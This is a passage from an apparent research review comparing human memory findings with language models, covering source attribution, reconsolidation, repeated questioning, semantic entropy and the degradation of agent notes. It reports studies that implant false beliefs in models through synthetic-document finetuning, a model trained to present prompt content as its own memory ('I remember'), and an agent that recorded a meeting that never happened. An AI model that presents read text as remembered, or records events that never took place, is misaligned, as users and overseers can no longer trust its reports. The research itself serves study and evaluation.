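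Another of their experiments tested, in effect, whether the models could discount a bad source. They told the finetuned model that its recent training had included something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell only slightly. The same kind of instruction reduced belief substantially when the false claim had been in the prompt instead of the training data. To follow the instruction, a model has to identify which of its beliefs came from the suspect training. A person who learns that a tabloid made up its stories has the same problem with any story they no longer remember came from the tabloid.

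Slocum and colleagues also asked models directly which false claim their recent training had taught them. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone could name the implanted claim for some topics, but they named it about as often when asked for a *true* claim from recent training. The researchers conclude that training had made the topic more likely to come up anywhere. The two questions alone can't establish this conclusion, because a model with source memory for its recent training would also name the claim both times. Better evidence is that the same models brought up the claim when answering only distantly related questions. A stricter control would ask for a claim that was *not* in the recent training, since a model with source memory should then stop naming the implanted one. The extra web pages and the marker made the models less likely to mention the claim where it was irrelevant,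 and models trained with both could hardly identify it.

The weights did retain something that set most of the implanted claims apart. Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to separate false statements from true ones on 59 topics, then tested them on a sixtieth. The classifiers caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the classifiers relied on this difference. If so, the weights had retained traces of the documents' style, much as a human memory retains the sound of a voice. The experiment provides no evidence that the model used these traces to judge where a claim came from.

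### Whether models learn more from reliable sources

Other experiments suggest that sources do affect what a model learns. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They finetuned Pythia-2.8B on questions and answers about the aliases and on short definitions linking each alias to a famous person. Every definition began with one of two random strings, which represented two sources. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the second never did.

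In the next stage, the model processed definitions of new aliases with no questions to check them against. It later answered questions about them more accurately when their definitions had the reliable string. The two strings meant nothing beforehand, and the new definitions were all correct, so the difference must come from what the model learned in the first stage. The effect was small but was consistent over 20 runs, and it grew as the researchers made the strings more reliable signs of accuracy. But when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on definitions with a third, unfamiliar string than on those with the reliable one, which they could not explain.

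It can be true both that famous institutions had no effect and that models preferred reliable strings, because the experiments differed in at least three ways. The random strings had a track record within the training data, whereas nothing in the synthetic documents rewarded the model for treating a famous institution as more accurate than an invented one. The institutions also varied from document to document, while each string appeared in identical form on a large share of the definitions. Finally, when 40,000 documents agree, their source may do little to increase belief. Belief in the more plausible claims was already high at 10,000 documents, so a small advantage for credible sources would be hard to see. Slocum and colleagues limit their conclusion to their setting. An experiment with around 2,000 documents per claim, in which a source with a good record contradicts one with a bad record,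 would be a much better test of whether the two results conflict.

Neither result shows that a model can name a source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried to recover the string by training a simple classifier on the model's activations while it answered a question about an alias. When the definitions gave the string first, then the alias, then the name, the classifier performed at chance. It could not even determine whether the training data had included a definition of that alias. So the source affected how well the model learned the fact but left no trace that this classifier could detect. Similarly, people tend to give weight to reliable sources when they form a belief but seem to store most beliefs without noting the source, according to *The effect of disagreement on children’s source memory performance*.

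The classifier succeeded when the alias came before the string. Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect this with the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the alias comes first, the model has to learn which string follows it, whereas when the string comes first, the model practices only going from the source to the fact. Many real documents name their publisher or author at the top, which is the less helpful order for recovering a fact's source.

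### When the fact is in the prompt

When a false fact is in the prompt, its source can be recovered because the text is still there for the model to read. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in a labelled block of the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before the user's first message. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, tasks that depended on those facts. Another model judged whether each response followed the false fact and whether the answer or the visible reasoning named the prompt as the fact's source.

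On the main tests, the original Qwen3-8B almost always named the prompt as its source when it went along with the false fact. In a separate measurement with 80 facts, it named the prompt in nearly three-quarters of the responses that followed the false fact. It followed the fact in 30% of all responses, including 8% of all responses in which it didn't name the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 synthetic documents about one false fact, and gave them nothing about the fact in the prompt. These models typically asserted the fact as their own knowledge and made up supporting details. A model can therefore give the correct source for a false statement in its context window but no source for the same statement when it is stored in the weights.

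Sutradhar and Roger trained a third kind of model to treat the prompt as if it were memory. They used documents about thousands of false facts and put each document's fact in the labelled block before it. Then they tested the model with new false facts in the block. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on the new fact without mentioning the block in 86% of responses to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. In one example, the block in the prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model began its reasoning with "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995".

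That is a source error, since the model presented something it had just read as something it remembered. The model still had the information about the source, but training had changed what it reported. A phrase such as "I remember" is therefore poor evidence of where a fact came from, and a model's failure to mention the prompt doesn't prove that it couldn't identify the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger similarly worry that a further stage of training, in which they rewarded the model for not naming the prompt, could teach it not to mention the source without changing how it treats the fact.

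The habit of naming the prompt was also harder to remove in some cases. The trained models were more likely to credit the prompt for facts about events after their original training data ended. Sutradhar and Roger attribute this to the models having no earlier knowledge of those events. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, learned to act on about 90% of the false facts, but it acted on them without naming the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

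### Training a model to cite its sources

Ordinary training does not require a model to connect a fact with the document it came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) added that requirement in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They wrote 100,000 documents about fictitious people, each combining facts from two to four biographies, with every fact appearing in only one document. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of its subjects' surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

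In the first stage, they continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the documents with the identifiers inserted. In the second stage, called instruction tuning, they trained it to answer a question and then cite a document. For a question z, a correct answer r and the identifier c of the supporting document, this stage maximises

log P(r | z) + log P(c | r, z)

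The first term rewards the right answer, and the second rewards the right citation given the question and the answer. Khalifa and colleagues took the instruction-tuning examples from only half of the documents and tested the model on the other half. The tuning included no examples of citing those documents, so the model could cite them correctly only if it had connected their facts with their identifiers in the first stage.

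Whether this worked depended on where the identifier was placed. Putting it at the start of each document worked badly, as the reversal curse would suggest. Putting it once at the end also failed, probably because the model learned to produce it after a whole document rather than after a single fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked. The model then answered 88.8% of questions about the untuned half correctly, and for those correct answers, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time.

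The model could have found the right identifier by matching surnames, since the identifiers contain them and many questions name the person. Khalifa and colleagues compared the model's ten most likely identifiers for pairs of questions about different people with the same surname, and found an average overlap of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. With random eight-digit identifiers, which contain no surnames, the model's first choice was still right 39.8% of the time, whereas a random pick from 100,000 documents would almost never be right.

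Repeating the identifier increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. The model also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Copying individual facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. A less demanding version of the method puts the identifier only at the end and trains the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. It also worked on the untuned half and did less harm to the model's prediction of ordinary prose.

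Huang and colleagues extended the idea to real text from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific papers, using document titles as identifiers. They found that adding the title at the end of each document helped with memorised quotations but rarely with questions that paraphrased or combined facts. Their solution, active indexing, adds machine-written exercises. Some give the model a title and require it to recall what the document says about a topic, while others give it facts and require the title. With Qwen-2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, this improved citation precision on every task, by up to 30.2 percentage points. Citations were still improving when the extra material reached sixteen times the size of the original collection. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave more correct answers but less reliable citations.

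Both methods restrict the model to identifiers that exist, so it can't invent a document. It can still cite the wrong document, and that citation will look as credible as a correct one.

A model can also give a correct citation for a fact it learned elsewhere. In the longer question-answering tasks, Huang and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the cited document supported the statement, even if the model had learned the statement from another source during its original pretraining. The fictitious biographies avoid this problem because each fact had only one possible source. So do the invented documents in another of Huang and colleagues' tasks, which did not exist until after the model's original training. With these materials, a correct citation is good evidence that the model's weights connect the fact with the document it came from.

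These results show that the sources are missing because of how developers choose to train models, and that developers can partly fix this, with trade-offs. The fix gives a model something close to a stored source label, which people mostly do without, according to Johnson and colleagues, so it doesn't make the model's memory more human.

### Applying the check to a human finding

A finding about source errors applies only where there are at least two possible sources and a record of which one was right. Johnson and Mitchell report, for example, that people confuse sources more often when the sources resemble each other. This doesn't predict whether an ordinary model will get a birth year right from its weights, because the model can produce the right year even if its source can't be recovered. A researcher could test the prediction on a model trained to cite documents by making some of the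 documents more alike and checking whether the model cites the wrong one more often.

It is simple to test whether a model can recover the source of a fact in its context window. A researcher can put two reports in the prompt and ask which one gave a certain figure. The researcher knows the answer and can vary how similar the reports are. The researcher should also ask about a figure that appears in neither report, to catch a model that always names one of them.

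External memory can carry literal source labels, because a developer can have the software automatically record where each note came from. A source that the agent records itself is less trustworthy. The office-shop agent, for example, wrote a note about a meeting that never took place.

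## Check whether recalling a fact changes what is stored

Remembering an event can change how a person remembers it later, but answering a question does not change a language model's weights. Human findings that depend on recall altering memory therefore don't apply to the knowledge stored in a fixed model's weights. They may still apply to a conversation, where earlier answers stay in the context window, or to an agent that rewrites its notes.

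### Reconsolidation in rats

A new memory is fragile until a process called consolidation stabilises it. According to reconsolidation theory, recalling a consolidated memory makes it fragile again for a limited time, until the brain stores it again. Psychologists had long assumed that a memory stayed stable once it was consolidated.

The best-known evidence comes from rats. In *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (2000), Nader, Schafe and LeDoux paired a tone with a foot shock so that the rats learned to freeze at the tone. A day later, the researchers played the tone alone to make the rats recall the shock, then immediately infused the amygdala, a brain region important for fear, with a drug that blocks protein synthesis. In later tests, the rats behaved as if they had forgotten the shock.

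Two comparisons tied this loss to recall. Rats given the drug without hearing the tone kept their fear, as did rats given it six hours after the tone. The drug also worked when the researchers waited 14 days instead of one before playing the tone, so it was not just interrupting the original consolidation. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* notes that researchers first reported reconsolidation in 1968, but the field had essentially forgotten it.

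Later results with rats are mixed. *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats* (Luyten, Schnell and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments with four drugs, including an exact repeat of one published study. None produced amnesia. Together, the data were about ten times as likely if the drugs had no such effect as if they had one. However, Luyten and colleagues injected the drugs into the body rather than the amygdala, so they did not repeat the experiment from 2000. Also, in one of their checks on the drugs, rats that received a drug straight after training froze more than the others, although the drug should have weakened the new memory.

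*Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues, 2021) found evidence of publication bias in this research, so the published successes probably overstate how easily the effect appears. A 2022 review, *Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation* (Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten), also describes contradictory findings. According to Pillai's summary of that review in *A reconsideration of reconsolidation*, there is plenty of evidence for amnesia after a reminder, but the mechanism is unclear.

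### Recall and later memory in people

Experimenters can't infuse such drugs into people's brains, so they usually have people learn something new just after recalling something old. In an influential 2003 study, Walker and colleagues taught people to tap a sequence of digits such as 41342 on a keyboard. The next day, one group of 16 tapped the old sequence again and then immediately learned a new one. By the third day, their accuracy on the old sequence had dropped by about 57%. People who skipped either the reminder or the new sequence improved.

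Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, repeated this experiment four times with 64 people in total. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on average. They then tried three variations, with 48 people and sequences that resembled phone numbers or passwords. When later tested on the old sequence, people who had recalled it before learning the new one scored 0.64, where 1 is perfect recall, compared with 0.49 for people who had not recalled it first. The theory predicts that the first group would score lower, though the difference may be due to chance. FORRT's replication database entry, *Dissociable stages of human memory consolidation and reconsolidation*, lists no other attempt to repeat the 2003 study.

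Other human findings have also been hard to replicate. Van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, tested 96 people and failed to replicate a study in which learning new pictures after recalling old ones had changed memory of the old ones. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, could not reproduce their own laboratory's earlier result with a drug and a fear memory, but a problem with the data makes that failure hard to interpret.

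Other experiments have succeeded. *Controlling unwanted memories* describes an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues in which people learned a set of 20 objects and, two days later, a second set. Those who were reminded of the first set before learning the second later mixed objects from the second set into their recall of the first. At least one direct replication of this kind of updating has succeeded. The change appeared when the experiment ran over three days but not over two, as the theory predicts if reconsolidation takes time.

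Even when memory changes, reconsolidation may not be the reason. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, found updating only when people were in the same mood at every session. This suggests the reminder, the new material and the test have to share a context, an explanation that does not require the old memory to become unstable. In *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, recalling a fear before training to overcome it reduced the fear soon afterwards, apparently through a different mechanism from the one that produces the longer-lasting effect.

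Hardwicke and colleagues place the dispute within an older one about forgetting. Someone who performs worse on a later test may have a damaged memory or an intact one that is harder to retrieve, and behaviour alone rarely shows which. With a language model, anyone who has the weights can easily check whether answering changed them by comparing the files before and after.

A simpler claim is that people's later memories resemble what they recalled earlier, whatever the mechanism. Bridge and Paller (2012), in *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion*, had 12 people learn where 180 objects belonged on a screen. The next day, the participants placed 120 of the objects from memory, without feedback. On the third day, they placed all 180. They put 69% of the 120 objects closer to the spot they had chosen the day before than to the spot they had studied. Recall also helped,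 because they placed these 120 objects more accurately than the 60 that had not appeared on the second day.

The 69% figure does not prove that recall changed the memory. If someone's memory of where an object was had already shifted before the second day, they would put the object in the same wrong place twice even if recall changed nothing. In Bridge and Paller's recordings of brain activity, signals that began about 0.7 seconds after an object appeared on the second day predicted how closely the final placement would follow that day's choice. This further evidence fits the idea that the brain was storing the choice, but it is a correlation.

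A model with fixed weights can repeat the same wrong answer for months without storing any of its answers.

### Asking a fixed model the same question again

Suppose someone asks a model a question q in ten fresh sessions, with the same settings and with search and memory features switched off. If θ stands for the weights, the probability of a particular series of answers is

P(a_1, …, a_10 | q) = P_θ(a_1 | q) × P_θ(a_2 | q) × … × P_θ(a_10 | q)

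Every factor has the same θ and q, and none contains an earlier answer, so the ten answers are independent draws from one distribution, like ten rolls of the same loaded die.

In a hypothetical example, a model asked where a minor poet was born wrongly answers Lyon 70% of the time and correctly answers Dijon 30% of the time. Ten fresh sessions would most likely produce seven Lyons and three Dijons, and 92% of such experiments would produce between five and nine Lyons. All ten answers would match in only 3% of experiments, so ten sessions would almost always show that the model has no settled answer.

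Repeated sessions don't show which answer is right. If a model answers Lyon 70% of the time, Lyon wins a majority in 85% of ten-session experiments, and running a thousand sessions would only bring the observed share closer to 70%. If a second model answers Lyon 99% of the time and a third answers Dijon 99% of the time, each gives ten matching answers in about 90% of experiments, so the degree of agreement across sessions doesn't show which model is right. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, and it is evidence of truth only to the extent that the model's stable answers to that kind of question tend to be true.

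The answers also depend on temperature, a setting in most software that controls how often it picks less likely tokens. If each city is a single token, the probability of each becomes proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T. Lyon's probability is its original 70% at T = 1, rises to 84% at T = 0.5, and approaches 100% as T approaches 0. Ten identical answers at a temperature near zero therefore show only that Lyon is the model's most likely answer, not how likely Dijon was.

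In a single conversation, the model's input for its second answer also includes its first. The second answer then has the probability P_θ(a_2 | q, a_1), which can be very different from P_θ(a_2 | q). For example, each later answer might have a 95% chance of repeating the first, whichever city that was.

| Result of asking ten times | Ten fresh sessions | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of wrong answers | 70% | 68% |
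| All ten answers match | 3% | 63% |
| All ten answers are wrong | 3% | 44% |
| All ten answers are right | below 0.001% | 19% |

The model is no more accurate in the conversation, but it looks far more certain. The weights are the same in both columns. The first answer samples the knowledge stored in those weights, while the next nine mostly measure how strongly the model keeps to what it has already written.

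### Finding errors through inconsistency

Independence between sessions is the basis of a family of methods for detecting errors. The best known comes from Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample several answers to a question and group them by meaning, so that "Lyon" and "He was born in Lyon" count as the same answer. To decide whether two answers belong together, another model checks whether each implies the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is roughly

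H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0. Seven answers of Lyon and three of Dijon give 0.61, and ten different cities would give 2.30. A given answer is more likely to be wrong when the entropy is higher.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A version that treated every wording as a different answer, regardless of meaning, reached 0.69. The method works because a model with little information about a subject tends to give a different answer each time.

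Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, which they call confabulations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reserves the same word for persistent errors, so a reader who sees that a method "detects confabulations" has to check which kind the researchers mean. A consistency test cannot catch an error that the model makes every time, as it probably would with the false baking temperature that Slocum and colleagues implanted.

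Agreement across samples is also one way to measure a model's confidence. It has the same limit there, and each sample must come from a fresh session. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation tests how the model responds to its earlier answer and to a hint of doubt.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

The 95% figure is invented, but it illustrates a real tendency. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions such as whether a given number is prime. The models often began with a wrong yes or no and then supported it with a false claim, such as an incorrect factorisation. When shown those claims in separate sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%.

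The weights therefore often held enough information to reject a claim that the same model had just made. The false claim followed from an answer the model had already given, which was in its context window. Current models usually reason before they answer, so they are less likely to settle on an answer in the first word. But their later text still depends on their earlier text, so an early mistake in a long piece of reasoning can have the same effect.

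A fixed model comes closest to Bridge and Paller's result when its first answer stays in the context window and influences the next one. Deleting the first answer from the context window removes its influence completely, whereas telling a person to disregard an earlier account does not.

### Training on a model's own answers

A model's answers can change its weights if a developer trains the model on them, and many developers train models on text that models wrote. What happens to an error then depends on which answers the developer keeps for training.

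Suppose the developer of the model in the example collects ten of its answers and trains it until it gives each city exactly as often as the sample did. Lyon's expected share is still 70%, so a single round does not favour the error on average. But the share in each sample can differ by chance from the model's current share, and the next round starts from the share in that sample. After enough rounds the model gives only one answer, with a 70% probability that it is Lyon and a 30% probability that it is Dijon.

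Developers more often train a model on only some of its answers. If the developer in this example trains only on the most common of the ten answers, Lyon is the target in 85% of cases, and the training makes the error more stable. If the developer instead checks each answer against a reliable biography and trains only on the correct ones, the model learns Dijon. Training on the most common answer resembles the human process that Bridge and Paller propose, in which people store what they recalled along with any error in it. But it happens when a developer chooses to train the model, not whenever a user asks a question.

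Products that appear to learn from their users generally do so without changing the model's weights. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as fixed-weight models with editable text memory. Companies replace their models from time to time, so anyone who repeats a question over several months should record the exact version to avoid mistaking the effect of an update for an effect of recall.

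### Agents that rewrite their notes

External memory is the only store that routinely changes while an agent is in use. It changes when the agent summarises, merges or edits what it has stored, often after every task. Reading a note seldom changes the note. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*, observe that most systems update their memory when new information arrives and treat retrieval as the end of the process.

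Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tracked notes that models had written about long conversations through repeated rewriting. They counted errors about when an event happened and errors about whether it was planned, uncertain or already done.

| Model that wrote the notes | Error | At first writing | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | Planned, uncertain or done | 15.8% | 78.1% |
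| Qwen | Timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | Planned, uncertain or done | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Liu and Zhao call these trends descriptive because the settings and the set of notes also varied between rounds, so it is unclear from the numbers how much of the increase rewriting caused. In one of their examples of an error, a woman named Sharon Brown said in the original conversation that she hoped to set up a sports academy and had a supportive social network. The stored note said that she was actively building the academy and that her network supported that effort. The model made this change when it first wrote the note, so an agent's memory can be wrong before any rewriting begins.

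Such errors affect later answers. When Liu and Zhao gave three models a distorted note instead of a correct one, the failure rate on questions about it rose by 84 to 93 percentage points. Removing the note raised the rate slightly more, by 93 to nearly 100 points. But a distorted note poses a different problem for the user, because an answer based on it may look well supported.

Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the updating itself does harm. They gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without any memory. The model then wrote lessons for its future use while it could see the correct solutions. When it wrote lessons from all the puzzles in one update, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round.

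If puzzles are chosen because a model has just solved them, its accuracy will probably fall somewhat on later attempts, since luck plays a part in any success. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the procedure ten times on a wider set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updating and 38.5% after ten. Luck in choosing the puzzles can't explain the drop from 55.1% to 38.5%, because both figures come after the first pass of updating.

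Four recent models were also free to inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps of similar puzzles.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better at the end than it had without notes, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse.

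To find out which part of updating lowers accuracy, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 process the same puzzles in the same order under different restrictions. With ordinary updating, which lets the model edit old notes, accuracy at step 400 was 43.2%. It was 50.0% when the model could only add notes, 64.0% when it could add and delete but not edit, and 70.0% when it could only add and could not read its earlier notes while writing new ones. Keeping the full records of past attempts, without summaries, gave 76.6%.

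Zhang and colleagues name editing old notes as the most damaging single step. Their figures suggest that reading old notes matters more, because forbidding edits gained about 7 points and then hiding the earlier notes gained another 20. If so, the problem is similar to one in conversations, where the model's earlier text shapes what it writes next, except that an agent's notes carry the problem from one session to another.

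This rewriting is not reconsolidation in the psychologists' sense, because it did not depend on the agent having just recalled the note. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, come closer to testing for reconsolidation with what they call the reconsolidation window. In each of the test's 14 episodes, an agent's memory system stores a fact and later receives new evidence about it over a series of sessions, sometimes after an explicit reminder. The system should accept a reliable correction and resist a weak or misleading one. Across 56 questions, six memory systems scored between 44.6% and 89.3%, while a model that could read the whole episode scored 91.1%.

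These scores are weak evidence on whether recall makes an agent's notes easier to change, because Ding and Wu report no comparison between facts the agent had just recalled and facts it had not. They also find that systems that did well on this test did well on their three others, with correlations above 0.85, so the scores mostly reflect general competence. Their analysis of mistakes is more useful. The lowest-scoring system, Mem0, made 27 errors on questions about who had supplied information, and in 20 of them the stored notes no longer contained the source. The highest-scoring system, A-MEM, keeps more of the original context and had only 2 errors of that kind.

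A direct test would be easy to run. A researcher could copy an agent and its notes, ask one copy about a stored fact, and then give both copies the same weak contradiction. If only the questioned copy changed its note, recall would have caused the change. Adding a third copy that receives the contradiction much later would reproduce the delayed condition of the rat experiment. Experiments on people can't include this comparison, because nobody can copy a person along with their memories.

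Developers can also build an agent whose memory does change on retrieval. The system by Song and colleagues stores memories as points in a network and gives each link between them a weight w from a small minimum up to 1. After answering a question, the agent reviews the memories it retrieved and may strengthen a link according to

w ← w + c(1 − w)

where c is its confidence in the change. A link with a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.9 if c is 0.8. The agent can also weaken links or add new ones, but this step leaves the text of the memories alone. Song and colleagues report that it improved performance, and the full system scored 76.0% on one test of long conversations, against 68.8% for the best competitor. Recall in this system changes which memories the agent will find next time. A false note could become easier to find, but it would not become more false.

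### Questioning a witness and questioning a model

Questioning a witness again risks changing the testimony. St Jacques, Olm and Schacter (2013) studied people who had taken a museum tour. They explain in *Neural mechanisms of reactivation-induced updating that enhance and distort memory* that a reminder can strengthen a memory but also let new information into it. *Controlling unwanted memories* describes a related experiment in which people looked at photographs from their own visit and then at photographs from a different tour. Being reminded of their own visit made them more likely to remember the unfamiliar photographs as part of it. The risk to testimony doesn't depend on whether reconsolidation is the right explanation, so investigators still need to question witnesses carefully despite the failed replications.

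Repeatedly questioning a fixed model in fresh sessions is harmless, and it is the best way to find out how much an answer varies. An investigator can even ask a leading question in one session and a neutral one in the next, because the first does not affect the second. This is not possible with a human witness, because the first question may change what the witness remembers.

However, fresh sessions are a poor substitute for several witnesses. Two people who saw the same accident from different places have separate evidence about it, but ten sessions with one model all draw on the same weights, so false information in those weights can affect all ten. Consulting one reliable biography is a better way to check a birthplace than asking the model another hundred times.

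| What someone questions again | What the first answer may have changed | How to remove its influence |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The memory, or how easily the person can reach it | No reliable method exists |
| A fixed model in a fresh session | Nothing | Nothing to remove |
| A fixed model in the same conversation | The context window | Start a new session |
| An agent that keeps notes | The notes, or the links between them | Restore a copy from before the first question |
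| A model after training on its own answers | The weights | Go back to the earlier weights |

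## Find out what the confidence signal measures

When a student in a DRM experiment rates how sure she is that she heard *chair*, she is reporting how the memory seems to her. With a language model, we can ask how sure it is or read the probability of each token in its answer, and these two measures can disagree about the same answer. We therefore can't use a human finding about confidence to predict a model's behavior until we specify which measure the finding applies to.

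### What makes people confident in a memory

A confidence rating mixes the two experiences that psychologists separate with "remember" and "know" judgements. *Examining the effects of pleasantness ratings on correct and false recognition* explains why the difference matters for the DRM procedure. The lure feels to people much like a word from the list, so their false recognition can't just be the result of guessing or a greater readiness to answer "old".

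According to *Age-related differences in the relationship between confidence and false memory*, some theories treat recollection as all-or-nothing and link it to the highest confidence, with familiarity usually producing less confidence. Others hold that both vary in strength, so strong familiarity can also make someone very sure. A high confidence rating alone therefore doesn't show that a person recalled any detail.

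Confidence also depends on things unrelated to the original event, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition* (Windsor, Dering and Donaldson, 2026) cites an experiment by Busey and colleagues in which people studied dim photographs of faces. Brightening the photographs at the test made people more confident but no more accurate.

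Windsor and colleagues tested whether confidence depends more on the experience of remembering or on being right. In their first study, 64 students looked at 160 photographs of natural scenes. They then saw 36 pairs, each with one old photograph and one new one, and tried to pick the old one. After each choice they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and said whether they remembered the picture. Average confidence was 63 when they remembered it and 28 when they did not. The difference was smaller for accuracy, with an average of 50 when they were right and 41 when they were wrong. Remembering explained 32.8% of the variance in confidence, and accuracy explained 2.1%.

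These figures exaggerate the contrast. With two pictures to choose from, a guess is right half the time, and confidence can't predict which guesses will be right. The students also rated their confidence just before reporting whether they remembered, so the rating may have influenced the report.

The second study reduced the first problem by scoring accuracy on a scale. It used data from 29 people, who tried to recall where on a circle a cross had appeared before each photograph. Accuracy explained just over 20% of the variance in confidence, so people's confidence follows accuracy better than the first study suggests. The vividness of the remembered photograph explained more, about half.

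### When confident people are wrong

Highly confident answers are usually more accurate. In the first study by Windsor and colleagues, students were right 78% of the time when their confidence was 76 or more, compared with 57–61% at lower levels. But how often a high rating is right depends on what else is in the test. In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, students were sure they had heard 75% of the list words, 58% of the critical lures and almost none of the unrelated words. On a test with equal numbers of list words and unrelated words, a "sure" rating would be right almost every time. With equal numbers of list words and lures, it would be right only 75/(75 + 58), or 56%, of the time.

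Confidence and accuracy can even be negatively correlated. *Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events* reports both positive and negative correlations from a single procedure, in which people studied words from categories and then rated their confidence on a recognition test. The correlation was positive for the words they had studied. Since the materials were the same, differences between word lists can't explain the reversal.

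In *The Strength of Target Representations Drives Mnemonic Discrimination*, Kirwan, Chipman and colleagues (2026) measured how the reversal depends on similarity and time. In their second experiment, 88 people studied pictures of 128 everyday objects. The test contained exact repeats, entirely new objects, and lures at five levels of similarity to a studied object. People answered "old" or "new", rated their confidence in that answer as high or low, and, if they had answered "new", said whether the object resembled one they had studied. Everyone took one test within minutes and another, with different objects, after one, three or seven days.

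For exact repeats, confident answers were far more likely to be right. The same was true on the immediate test for lures at the four lower levels of similarity. But for the most similar lures, people were right more often when their confidence was low. Kirwan and colleagues suggest that such a lure brings the studied object to mind so completely that people mistake the lure for the original.

After a day or more, low-confidence answers were more accurate than high-confidence ones for lures overall. This reversal depends partly on the scoring. People who had forgotten the original often called a less similar lure "new" with high confidence and failed to say that it resembled anything. Kirwan and colleagues counted this as a miss, even though the confidence rating was about whether the picture was an exact repeat, and the person was right that it wasn't. The most similar lures provide clearer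 evidence, because people confidently called them "old" immediately and after one and three days.

Windsor and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect. Their students were more confident when the new photograph resembled a different studied picture than when it resembled the correct one (an average of 48.7 versus 44.6). That difference is clear, but the difference in accuracy (59% versus 63%) could easily be due to chance.

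### Token probability, stated confidence and internal signals

Researchers can multiply an answer's token probabilities to get the probability of the whole answer. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Longer answers tend to have lower products because they contain more tokens, so researchers often average the logarithms instead and convert the result back to a probability, which here is 0.71 per token. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability. If a model gives 50% to "Lyon" and 40% to "In Lyon", it gives the city 90% in total, so either figure alone understates the model's confidence in that city.

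Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. The model generates it one token at a time, like any other text, so the probability of generating the phrase "90% sure" may be far from 90%.

Internal signals are patterns in a model's activations that correlate with whether an answer is right or with how much confidence the model's output will express. Researchers find them by training classifiers on the activations. A classifier can succeed even if the pattern has no effect on what the model writes, so researchers also need to change the pattern and see whether the output changes.

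How often a model gives the same answer across fresh sessions is another measure of its confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that this resembles Asher Koriat's theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. They also report that measures based on token probability tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does.

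### Calibration and discrimination

Any of these signals can be good in one way and bad in another. Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

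ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

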